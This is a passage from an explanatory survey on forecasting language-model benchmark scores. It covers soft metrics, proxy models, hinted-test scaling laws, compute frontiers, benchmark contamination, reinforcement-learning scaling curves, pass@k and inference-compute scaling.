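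*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) objects to scoring multiple-choice tests by the probability of the right option alone, because that doesn't measure whether a model can tell right options from wrong ones. Schaeffer and colleagues documented the importance of the wrong options in detail a few months later. The paper by Du's team also objects to the Brier score. On a four-choice test, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, and one that gives every option a quarter averages half that, 0.75, although neither model has learned anything about the questions.

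*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du's team as concluding that abilities appear when pretraining loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains under soft metrics. The 2025 survey lists tasks, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table, that still show discontinuities under other metrics. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), Snell, Wallace and colleagues still saw jumps on MMLU and CommonsenseQA when they used probabilities as the metric.

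The evidence supports part of each position, because some jumps vanish under a soft metric and others remain. Even when a jump vanishes, a forecaster who wants to predict how many problems a model will solve must still convert the soft metric back into a hard score. Researchers have since tried several ways to get useful information from models that solve almost nothing.

### Scoring models on worked solutions

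In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) looked for a soft metric that would work with a one-billion-parameter model. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, such a model's accuracy was noisy and tended to fall as it trained on more text, although larger models improved steadily on the same data.

The rBridge metric measures a small model's loss on each token of solutions written by a much stronger model. It gives more weight to tokens the stronger model assigned high probability, which is meant to emphasize the reasoning over incidental choices such as line breaks and numbering. Written-out reasoning also resembles pretraining text more than a benchmark's answer key does. Across five benchmarks, using this reasoning instead of the answer key lowered the small model's average loss by 75 percent.

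Koh's team used rBridge scores from the small model to predict the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model trained on the same amount of the same text. The average error across six benchmarks was 1.4 points, compared with 3.7 when they used the small model's accuracy instead. On GSM8K, the error fell from 5.2 points to 1.8. Without the token weights, the average error was still only 1.5 points, so most of the improvement came from the worked solutions.

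This was easier than forecasting a model that nobody has trained, because each prediction drew on most of the large model's scores. The team compared the two models at 15 points in training, from 250 billion to 3.75 trillion tokens, and repeatedly fitted a curve to four-fifths of the points to predict the rest. Needing those scores is reasonable for a team choosing between data sets, which needs only one large training run as a reference.

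Koh's team tested that use by fitting curves on one data set and applying them to another, predicting the scores of a 7-billion-parameter model from a small one. The prediction for GSM8K was 8.22 percent, and the actual score was 8.26 percent, but the prediction for CommonsenseQA was almost 10 points too high.

rBridge seems to work much less well across unrelated models. Its ranking of Patel and colleagues' 18 reasoning models had a correlation of only 0.33 with the true order, slightly worse than that of general loss. Patel and colleagues' own metrics followed smooth curves on hard reasoning tests as one model trained. When the curves were extended to about four times the compute, their predictions were off by an average of 3 percent of each metric's range.

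Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, learned the token weights from benchmark results instead of taking them from a stronger model. They used more than 50 open models and 550 examples of validation text. On benchmarks that included GSM8K, their mean squared errors were around 0.001, which corresponds to an error of about 3 percentage points. But the weights can't be learned this way from a new and very hard test, because the models' scores on it vary too little.

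### Fine-tuning to find the threshold

Snell and colleagues tried to predict only the pretraining loss at which a model starts to do better than guessing. Their method relies on fine-tuning models on the task, which makes the ability appear in weaker models. With more fine-tuning examples, it appeared in still weaker ones.

They described the score by a flat line followed by a rising one:

Score = g + s·max(L* − L, 0)

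L is the pretraining loss, L* the loss at which improvement starts, g the score before that point and s the slope after it. With m fine-tuning examples, the threshold follows

L*(m) = c + k(log m)^α

where c, k and α are fitted constants. The team fine-tuned checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model on different amounts of data and fitted both formulas together. They then reduced m to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the predicted threshold for a model without fine-tuning.

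The team checked the method's predictions using models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tasks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the actual threshold. To measure how far ahead the method worked, the team left out the better checkpoints. The method succeeded with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach the threshold on MMLU and GSM8K, and about half on CommonsenseQA and CoLA, a test of grammatical judgement.

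The standard of success was lenient, though. By the re-fitted Chinchilla formula, 0.1 nats corresponds to about an eightfold difference in compute for a well-balanced run of 10²² FLOPs, roughly the scale of these models. A prediction could therefore count as a success even if its error, measured in compute, was larger than the fourfold lead. Most of the errors were smaller than the 0.1-nat limit.

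Snell's team also tried APPS, a hard programming test on which Meta's Llama 2 models solved at most 0.16 percent of problems. They predicted that improvement would begin at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this, because the largest Llama 2 model had 70 billion. Knowing the threshold also reveals little about how quickly scores will rise once a model passes it.

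### Making the test easier by degrees

van Adrichem and colleagues leave the model alone and change the test. They give it a controlled amount of help, H, where H = 0 is the original benchmark, and study how accuracy depends on both help and compute. They tried three kinds of help:

- *Truncation* shows the model the first part of a correct solution. H is the fraction shown.
- *Masking* shows the whole solution with some words hidden at random. H is the fraction left visible.
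- *Logit mixing* brings in a stronger model, the teacher. At each token, the method adds H times the teacher's output scores to the model's own before choosing the next token.

The team removed the final answer from the solutions used for truncation and masking so that the model could not copy it. With masking at H = 0.5, every Delphi model of at least 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs scored above 7 percent on GSM8K. Without help, scores stayed near zero until 10²² FLOPs. Accuracy rose smoothly as H increased, and larger models generally still scored higher than smaller ones.

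More help had much the same effect as more compute. Suppose that raising H by 0.2 has the same effect as using ten times the compute. A 10²⁰-FLOP model with H = 0.6 would then score about the same as a 10²³-FLOP model without help. The lower-compute model's results with hints therefore contain information about the higher-compute model's results without them.

The joint law expresses this in one formula:

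Accuracy = max(F, b + (A − b)·σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂H + β₃))

σ is the standard sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)). F is the floor at which weak models sit, A is the ceiling, and b is the sigmoid's lower limit. The ratio of β₂ to β₁ is the exchange rate between help and compute. To make a forecast, the team fitted all six constants to small models at every level of help, then set H to zero and C to the compute of the large model.

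The best results came from logit mixing, with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the teacher and a correct solution in its prompt. Fitted to Delphi models of at most 10²⁰ FLOPs, the law predicted the 10²³-FLOP model's accuracy to within 3 percentage points of the actual 25.9 percent. A standard law fitted to the same models predicted 13 points too low. The extrapolation covered a factor of 1,000 in compute, far more than in the downstream forecasts that Gadre's and Krajewski's teams tested.

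The team also forecast how post-trained models, including Google's Gemma-3 and three generations of Alibaba's Qwen, would score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert questions. For these models, they averaged the truncation and masking forecasts and used parameter count instead of compute. Across these families and the Delphi ladder, hinting reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

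The standard law is a weak baseline in this comparison, because scores near zero barely constrain a sigmoid's predictions for larger models. Fitted to the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, the standard law predicted that the 32-billion-parameter model would score nearly 100 percent on AIME, but the model scored 12 percent. The hinted forecast was off by 3 points. A sensible forecaster would have distrusted the standard law's prediction but, without the hinted forecast, would have had nothing to replace it with.

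Predicting accuracy from loss did not solve the problem either. The team measured each Delphi model's loss on the GSM8K solutions and fitted a second curve from that loss to accuracy. With only the small models in the fit, the forecasts stayed near zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. Adding eleven stronger outside models corrected the second curve, but the curve was so steep that small errors in the predicted loss became large errors in the predicted accuracy. A developer training the strongest model yet has no such outside models to add.

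A hint must also reveal differences between models that all score zero. If a test hands over the correct answer with probability H, accuracy becomes H + (1 − H) times the original score, so every model that starts at zero now scores H. The resulting curves are smooth but useless for forecasting. Partial solutions do reveal differences, because a better model can do more with them.

Most of the small Delphi models could make little use of truncated solutions, which explains some of the weaker results. None of those trained with less than 10²² FLOPs scored above 12 percent, even when shown the whole solution without its final answer. In extrapolations of more than tenfold, forecasts were too low with masking alone and too high with truncation alone, so their average benefited from errors that happened to cancel. Random variation between training runs also affected the forecasts. With logit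 mixing, the mean error over nine choices of fitting set was 3.3 points when the team averaged several runs at most compute budgets, but 10.2 points with only the original runs.

Logit mixing also needs a stronger teacher with the same tokenizer. When the team used a larger model from the same family instead, it tended to write unnatural solutions that mentioned the hint, and the forecasts were poor. At the same H, smaller Qwen2.5 models sometimes scored higher than larger ones because the teacher overruled their less confident choices more often.

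All the methods need correct solutions. The team obtained these from leading models for AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, and used only 176 of the latter's 2,500 questions. People would have to write the solution to a problem that no model can yet solve, and an open research problem may have no solution for them to write.

The GSM8K result is also a test against a score that was already known. The team chose the form of their law after studying results from the full set of models, including those they later held out. Marin's published loss forecasts were a stricter test. Even so, hints are the most promising of these methods for predicting an actual score far beyond the fitted models:

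| Work | What the method needs | Distance tested | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | Worked solutions and scores from a large reference run | 1 to 13 billion parameters | 1.4 points on average |
| Snell and colleagues | Model weights and training examples for the task | 2 to 4 times the compute | Within 0.1 nats, for the threshold only |
| van Adrichem and colleagues | Worked solutions, plus a stronger teacher for logit mixing | 1,000 times the compute | Within 3 points on GSM8K |

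### When later models do better with the same compute

These methods mostly assume that the large model will be trained with the same recipe as the small ones, but a forecast two years ahead also has to allow for better recipes. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a relation between pretraining compute and score lasts. The study covered about 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and 2,400 newly evaluated ones, with releases up to March 2026.

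Models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently, depending on what developers did after pretraining. Zhang's team therefore estimated an upper boundary, the score that 98 percent of models at a given compute do not exceed. They fitted a sigmoid curve, weighting a model above it 49 times as heavily as one equally far below. They preferred this boundary to the single best score because the best score depends heavily on how many models people have trained and on a few odd results.

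They divided the leaderboard into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted the boundary in one period and checked it in the next. If nothing had changed, 98 percent of the new models would again fall below it. The actual share was within 2 percentage points of that on four of the six tests, which covered general knowledge, graduate-level science and two kinds of verbal reasoning. The boundary moved upwards for hard competition mathematics (MATH Level 5) and, to a lesser extent, for following instructions.

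The other four were stable, but Zhang's team checked each boundary only within the range of compute that both periods shared, so they did not test extrapolation to larger models. Averaged over all six tests, the share of models below the boundary was off by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute was off by only 3.6.

The mathematics boundary kept advancing among models released after the leaderboard closed, mainly at high compute. The change was much larger for models of a fixed size. At 13 billion parameters, the fitted boundary in mathematics rose from 3 percent at the start of the data to 94 percent at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, it rose from 15 to 52 percent. Extra training probably explains part of these gains, because a newer model of the same size can have used far more compute. Training a model with 13 billion parameters takes about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs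 on 2 trillion tokens, and ten times as much on 20 trillion.

Post-training is another likely cause. Before post-training, models were already close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro but far below it on mathematics. Zhang and colleagues count only the compute used to pretrain the base model, so spending more on reinforcement learning raises a model's score without raising its counted compute. In a smaller set of leading models, including closed ones, they found no tendency for scores on MATH Level 5 or a mock AIME to rise with pretraining compute, although scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, did rise.

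A boundary fitted to 2024's models would therefore have greatly underestimated later mathematics scores. Pretraining compute remains a better guide to scores on knowledge tests, where post-training adds less.

### Leaked questions

Some of the rise in mathematics scores could also come from contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer it could not have worked out. If contamination is more common in newer models, a forecaster will mistake its effect for faster progress and extrapolate from it.

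One model in the leaderboard data, with only about a billion parameters and "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 48 percent on MATH Level 5, while the next best model built on the same base scored 8 percent. Zhang's team did not investigate the cause, but suspicious results like this are one reason they did not use the highest score at each level of compute. On an older version of the leaderboard, scores on GSM8K and several other tests stopped improving much with compute. The team attributes this to the tests being too old, badly contaminated, or both.

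They also looked for contamination on AIME 2025 by comparing it with MATH-500. All the models in the comparison came out after MATH-500, so leaked questions from that test could have affected any of them. Leaks from AIME 2025 could have affected only models released after 6 February 2025. The team fitted this relation:

logit(AIME score) = α + β·logit(MATH-500 score) + γ·(1 if released after the exam, otherwise 0)

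The logit of a score s is log(s/(1 − s)). A positive γ means newer models did better on AIME than expected from their MATH-500 scores. With 90 models, the estimate of γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues report no clear sign of contamination but say they cannot rule out a modest effect.

The comparison could miss contamination, or suggest it where there is none. If newer models had also seen more of MATH-500, both scores would be too high and γ would understate contamination. If better training helped more on AIME's harder problems than on MATH-500, γ would be positive even if no questions had leaked. Testing existing models on a new exam avoids this problem. But a forecast made today about AIME 2025 concerns future models whose developers will have had years of access to its questions.

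## Extrapolating the gains from reinforcement learning

Pretraining compute does not account for the gains from reinforcement learning (RL), so forecasting them requires a separate curve of score against RL compute. Researchers have published several such curves since 2025, but have tested them over much smaller extrapolations than the 300-fold one in Marin's pretraining forecast.

### Where the training signal comes from

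In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model learns from differences in reward between several attempts at the same problem. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) measures compute by the total number of attempts, the product of problems per update, attempts per problem and updates. A run with 512 problems per update, 16 attempts per problem and 200 updates, the settings used in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, generates about 1.6 million attempts.

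The model learns nothing from a problem when all 16 attempts earn the same reward, and how often this happens depends on how hard the problem is. If the model solves the problem with probability p on each attempt, all 16 earn the same reward with probability p¹⁶ + (1 − p)¹⁶. That is 85 percent when p is 1 percent or 99 percent, and almost zero when p is 50 percent. Progress should therefore be slow while the model fails at nearly everything, faster in the middle, and slow again once it solves nearly everything, which is one reason to expect an S-shaped curve.

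### The sigmoid law and its test

Khatri and colleagues fitted this formula:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R(C) is the share of problems solved in one attempt after C GPU-hours of RL (a GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processor), and R₀ is the share before RL. A is the ceiling on that share, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

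The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Its longest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems, from which the team had held back 1,000 for testing. Every 100 updates, the model attempted each of the 1,000 test problems 16 times. The team ignored the first 1,500 GPU-hours, fitted the law to the scores up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and used it to predict the scores up to 100,000. The later scores lay close to the predicted curve. A run on a larger mixture-of-experts model, Meta's Llama-4 Scout, also followed its forecast, from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000.

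These are extrapolation factors of 2 and 2.8, and the forecast for the smaller model was easier than it sounds. By the fitted constants (A = 0.645, B = 1.70, C_mid = 10,909), that model had made 93 percent of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98 percent by 100,000. Doubling the compute would add at most 3 points, so a forecast of no change would have been nearly right. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems. The model's scores on AIME 2024 rose too, but Khatri and colleagues leave a full study of such generalization to later work.

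The choice of formula greatly affected the forecast. When the team fitted a power law that rises towards a ceiling, R = A − D/C^B, to the same stretch of the run, it gave a ceiling of 1.0, which would mean that the model eventually solves everything. The run levelled off near 0.65. Leaving out the first 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the power law's ceiling to 0.74, while the sigmoid's stayed at 0.645. The two formulas converge far above C_mid, and the power law gave the right ceiling when fitted to data from late in the run, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours, but by then there was little left to forecast.

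### A ceiling belongs to a recipe

Small details of training can change the ceiling. RL systems often generate solutions with one program and update the model with another, and because of rounding, the two programs compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences disturb the training because the size of each update depends on the ratio of the two probabilities. When Khatri's team switched the last layer to 32-bit arithmetic in both programs, the fitted ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

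The same precision fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model within ScaleRL, the team's final recipe. Removing any one component of ScaleRL changed the ceiling by no more than about 0.02, the margin of error the team estimated from three repeated runs. Removal mostly changed how fast the model approached the ceiling. On Scout, however, the fix helped even within ScaleRL. A forecaster therefore cannot predict one recipe's ceiling from another's by adding up known effects.

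Some larger changes to the ScaleRL runs did seem to raise the ceiling:

| Run | C_mid (GPU-hours) | Ceiling A |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (8 billion parameters) | 2,542 | 0.610 |
| Longer solutions, up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 11,272 | 0.645 |
| 2,048 solutions per update instead of 768 | 10,909 | 0.645 |
| Larger model (Scout) | 4,242 | 0.710 |

Longer solutions and bigger updates also slowed the model's improvement. According to the fitted curves, the standard run had made 79 percent of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the run with longer solutions had made only 18 percent. A team that compared them at that point would probably have dropped the run with longer solutions, even though it was the better one.

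Some recipes break down before they reach any ceiling. One modelled on DeepSeek's became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as the system cut off more solutions for exceeding the length limit. In these experiments, training usually went wrong once 10 to 15 percent of solutions were too long. The sigmoid doesn't account for this instability, so extrapolating from it requires tracking the share of truncated solutions as well as the score.

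### Why short runs do not reveal the ceiling

Even when the recipe stays the same, the early part of a run contains little information about the ceiling, A. The table compares two S-shaped curves for a model that solves 20 percent of problems before RL, with compute C in arbitrary units. The first curve has A = 0.65, B = 1 and C_mid = 10. The second has A = 1.0, B = 0.861 and C_mid = 29.75. The last column shows a straight line against log C, drawn through the scores at C = 1 and C = 10.

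| C | Ceiling 0.65 | Ceiling 1.0 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.1% | 24.1% | 24.1% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 29.7% | 32.9% |
| 10 | 42.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% |
| 20 | 50.0% | 53.2% | 48.0% |
| 100 | 60.9% | 79.2% | 60.9% |
| 1,000 | 64.6% | 96.3% | 79.3% |

Between C = 1 and C = 10, the two S-shaped curves differ by less than one percentage point. The gap grows to 3 points at C = 20, 18 at C = 100, and 32 at C = 1,000. If a forecaster's data ended at C = 10, a test at twice that compute would barely distinguish a model that levels off at 65 percent from one that eventually solves nearly every problem.

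More measurements help only to a limited extent. A test of 1,000 problems with 16 attempts each has a sampling error of at most 0.4 points, so many such tests could detect the small gap in the middle of the range if real training followed one of the formulas exactly. With 30 AIME problems and 32 attempts each, the error can reach 1.6 points. The ceiling from the 100,000-hour run is believable because the fitted data extended to more than four times C_mid, whereas the data in the example stop at or below C_mid.

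Fits to real training runs show the same weakness. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitting one run's MATH500 scores gave a ceiling of 1.0, the highest value the fit allowed. Fitting the same scores from another run on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, gave a ceiling of 0.485 when the team measured compute in GPU-hours and 0.380 when they measured it in updates.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, could not pin down the ceiling in most of their runs either, and fitted a straight line instead:

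R(C) = R_ref + b log₁₀(C/C_ref)

R_ref is the score at a chosen amount of compute, C_ref, and b is the gain from each tenfold increase. The line is a local approximation to the sigmoid, whose slope at any point is

b = 2.3B(R − R₀)(A − R)/(A − R₀)

This is largest halfway to the ceiling and falls to zero at both ends, so the returns a forecaster measures depend on which part of the run the data cover. Fitting the line doesn't require guessing a ceiling, but the line has no upper limit, and in the example it passes 100 percent at about C = 13,000.

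### Scores outside the training problems

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* tested the two laws in a harder way, using public benchmarks instead of problems held back from the training set. The team trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 48,000 mathematics problems, and another on the same problems plus 5,000 in programming. They fitted both laws to the first 200 updates, then continued training to 350, nearly twice the compute of the fitted range.

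Scores in mathematics stayed close to the predictions, while those in programming and planning strayed further. The straight line was the better predictor for the copy trained only on mathematics, but the other copy flattened out on several benchmarks, as the sigmoid predicted. A forecaster could not have chosen between the two laws by goodness of fit, because over the first 200 updates they had fitted almost equally well, with R² values less than 0.04 apart on every benchmark. The team also derives both laws from a simplified model of RL. The derivation holds only over a limited stretch of progress, so it supports short extrapolations but not long ones.

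Meta reported similarly regular gains for Muse Spark, a model it announced in April 2026. Both pass@1 and pass@16 on the training problems rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and accuracy on tasks outside the training set rose smoothly. This suggests that gains from RL can be regular in large commercial runs, though a smooth curve plotted after a run is weaker evidence of predictability than an accurate forecast made before it.

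Forecasts of "reasoning" in general also assume that gains spread from the training problems to other subjects. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found improvement on mathematics of varying difficulty but negligible transfer outside it. The results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* are more mixed. These are scores, in percent, before and after RL on the same 48,000 mathematics problems:

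| Benchmark | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ToolUse (calling software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

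After RL, Qwen improved at planning and science but got worse at using tools, while Gemma did the opposite. Some of the losses seem to reflect changes in habit more than in ability. On one ToolUse question, Qwen still made the correct call after RL, but then invented further interaction and repeated the call, which made the answer wrong. A curve that accurately predicts performance in mathematics after RL on mathematics can still be wrong about whether another skill will improve or decline.

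### How pretraining changes the RL curve

An RL curve describes a single pretrained model, but by the date of a forecast developers will have better ones. Shen and colleagues looked for a law that covers both stages. Trying many combinations with large language models would cost too much, so they used chess. They pretrained small language models on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and then applied RL on chess puzzles, with a reward only if every move was right. From 36 pretrained models of four sizes they fitted

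R = f(L) + g(N, T)·log₁₀(C_RL/C_ref)

The function f converts pretraining loss, L, into a score at the reference level of RL compute, with lower loss giving a higher score. The slope, g, grows with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens, T, and more weakly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, N. Better pretraining therefore raises the score at a given amount of RL and increases the gain from further RL. At 10²⁰ FLOPs of RL compute, models with lower loss almost always scored higher, with a rank correlation of −0.99 between loss and score.

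When the team left out one run at a time and predicted it from the rest, the typical error was 1.9 points, or 1.0 if they supplied the measured loss. When they left out all runs of one size at a time, the error was 1.3 to 1.7 points for the three smaller sizes but 4.8 for the largest, with 680 million parameters. Leaving out the largest size most resembles a real forecast, since the model being predicted is bigger than any in the fit.

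The law can also be used to estimate the best split of a compute budget between pretraining and RL. A small budget should go almost entirely to pretraining, because RL on a weak model achieves little. As budgets grew, the best share for RL rose from 5 to 32 percent for the model with 20 million parameters. Under the fitted law, the best share was about 20 percent for 50 million parameters and 28 percent for 680 million, each at the budget where that size became the best choice. These shares may not apply to language models, whose RL problems and pretraining text are very different.

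Shen's team tested part of the law on a one-billion-parameter language model that they pretrained mostly on mathematical text. They applied RL to 14 checkpoints, taken after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining. The later checkpoints improved faster and scored higher after the same amount of RL. This supports the link between pretraining loss and the score after RL, but because all the checkpoints came from one pretraining run at one model size, the experiment cannot separate the effect of loss from that of the number of tokens. It also did not test the best share for RL.

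Khatri and colleagues found a related advantage for a stronger starting model. Scout surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. Extending the RL curve of today's model would then underestimate its successor's performance, even if the curve predicted today's model perfectly.

### New abilities or better odds

Researchers disagree about whether RL teaches a model to solve new problems or makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. They usually test this with pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If the model solves the problem with probability p per attempt, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For p = 1 percent, pass@1 is 1 percent but pass@256 is 92 percent. A large k therefore reveals solutions that the model can produce but rarely does.

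Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt. As k grew to tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then passed them. In one experiment, the team followed a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters as it trained on 2,000 competition problems:

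| Updates | Training problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

RL almost tripled the model's single-attempt accuracy on the test problems but slightly narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL shifts probability towards solutions already present in the base model. On two AIME problems, they found that the base model gave high probability to the RL model's solutions. They also read the base model's correct answers to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in less than 5 percent of attempts. For 24 of the problems, at least one answer rested on valid reasoning, so lucky guesses do not explain the result.

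In the table, the score on training problems rose by 16 points between updates 150 and 450, while the score on test problems rose by 3. A forecaster who extended the training curve would have greatly overestimated the progress on test problems.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar pattern after a short RL run on a small mathematics model. It examined 29 GSM8K problems that the model, always choosing its most probable next token, got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The base model solved each of them within 64 randomly sampled attempts, but this is a mild test because it succeeded on 23.5 percent of attempts at these problems.

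By contrast, *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which the base model seemed to have nothing to build on. The researchers invented a programming language for puzzles from an old computer game, so the model could not have seen solutions during pretraining. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters solved none, even with 128 attempts at each. Ordinary RL failed because every attempt earned zero reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test that a program passed, before returning to all-or-nothing rewards. The model ended up solving all of these puzzles.

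The new skill carried over only partly. On a different set of programming tasks, which involved simulating bouncing balls, RL-trained models handled harder versions and combinations of familiar tasks, though less well as complexity grew. They did worst on tasks that needed a different kind of solution.

Other evidence falls between these positions. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* gave Qwen 1,024 attempts at each problem, before and after RL on mathematics:

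| Benchmark | Base, pass@1 | Base, pass@1024 | After RL, pass@1 | After RL, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 97.8% | 87.1% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 90.0% | 33.5% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 76.7% | 24.0% | 83.3% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 34.0% | 9.9% | 51.0% |

The AIME results are weaker evidence than they look. Each exam has 30 problems, and the fall on one exam and the rise on the other each come from two problems. On AIME 2024, the base model had solved one of the two lost problems only three times in 1,024 attempts, and the other only once. The gain on BoxNet, from 34 to 51 problems out of 100, is stronger evidence. It fits a pattern that the study also finds in earlier work, where RL tends to widen the range of problems a model can solve when the base model starts out solving few.

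Even a rise in pass@1024 does not prove that RL created an ability. If RL raises the chance of solving a problem from one in 10,000 to one in 100, pass@1024 goes from 10 percent to nearly 100 percent, though the model could already produce the solution before RL. In chess, researchers can check for this more directly by reading off the probability a model gives to every legal move. Shen and colleagues found that on easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it also raised the probability of correct moves that had started below 5 percent, but it reinforced wrong moves as well. In the larger models, pass@16 hardly changed.

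Reweighting explains most of what these studies found for ordinary RL runs on problems that the base model sometimes solves. The results on invented puzzles suggest that RL can do more than reweight. The base model may have had a tiny chance of solving those puzzles, but an ability that never appears in 128 attempts has no practical use, and gaining it would count as progress in any forecast.

### What each answer implies for extrapolation

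If RL only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, the base model's pass@k gives an advance estimate of how far pass@1 can rise. In the experiments of Yue and colleagues, pass@1 after training with each of six RL algorithms was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so gains could continue even if the base model sets the limit. The estimate also depends on k, and the right choice is unclear. On AIME 2024, Qwen's base model reached 66 percent with 64 attempts, 76 with 256 and 90 with 1,024. On a multiple-choice test the estimate is worthless, because with enough attempts a model can get every question right by guessing.

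Fitted ceilings can be far lower than such estimates. For the two Qwen runs in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the fitted sigmoids level off at 36 and 47 percent on AIME 2024. The same base model scored 63 percent after fine-tuning on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model, though it became much worse at programming and several other skills. Yue and colleagues likewise found that a model trained on a stronger model's solutions beat its base at every k they tried. On this view, the gains from RL on any one base model run out, so a long-range forecast has to include better pretraining or better teacher models.

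If RL can add abilities, the base model's pass@k does not limit what training can achieve, and a ceiling fitted before the model discovers a new method will be too low. The timing of such discoveries is hard to predict. When Sun and colleagues trained a model on invented puzzles, it solved less than 1 percent of them for about 450 updates after the warm-up, then suddenly improved to nearly 100 percent. Any curve fitted to those 450 updates would have predicted continued failure. An average over many kinds of problem might still rise smoothly if the jumps came at different times, but that is a conjecture.

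The sudden improvement also depended on partial credit, which is easy to give for programs that must pass a list of tests. Sun and colleagues note that grading the intermediate steps of a mathematical argument is expensive and hard to do at scale. RL may therefore need a way to reward partial progress before it can start to work on problems that a model never solves, and the amount of RL compute does not show whether one exists.

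## Extrapolating the gains from longer reasoning and repeated sampling

Reinforcement learning changes a model before anyone uses it. A user can also raise the score of a finished model by spending more compute on each question, either by letting it reason for longer, by having it make many attempts, or by setting many copies to work together. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, point out that deeper reasoning and parallel attempts have different trade-offs, and that the best balance depends on the model and the difficulty of the task. A forecast therefore needs a separate curve for each:

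| Use of inference compute | Curve usually fitted | What the curve assumes |
|---|---|---|
| One longer chain of reasoning, T tokens | Score = a + b log₁₀ T | Each tenfold increase in length brings as many new problems within reach as the last one did |
| k separate attempts, with a checker or a vote | −log(score) = c/k^b | Very hard problems get rarer in a regular way, and something picks out the right answer |
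| n agents that share the work | A line against log n, or an S-curve | The work can be divided, and coordination does not cost more than it gains |

The same number of tokens can take different amounts of compute, because each token takes more compute to generate as the context grows. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) estimates that generating a token takes 2N + 4ℓmt FLOPs, where N is the number of parameters, ℓ the number of layers, m the width and t the number of tokens already in the context. By this formula, a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192 uses about 1.8 times as much compute to generate one chain of 100,000 tokens as to generate ten chains of 10,000.

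### Straight lines against the logarithm of tokens

Average scores on reasoning tests often rise in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of the number of tokens, as in the charts OpenAI published for its o1 model in 2024. Ellis-Mohr's team derives the same pattern from a theory in which a model solves a problem by moving at random through a network of learned skills.

Like the straight lines fitted to RL runs, this one can only be the middle of an S-curve, because a sloping line would eventually pass the highest and lowest possible scores. Suppose each problem needs some minimum length of reasoning. The score at T tokens is then the share of problems that need T or fewer. On a logarithmic scale, it rises in a straight line only if as many problems need 10,000 to 100,000 tokens as need 1,000 to 10,000. Every test runs out of problems that need shorter or longer reasoning, so the line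 flattens at both ends. The slope depends on the mix of problems in the test as much as on the model, so a forecaster can't apply it to a different test.

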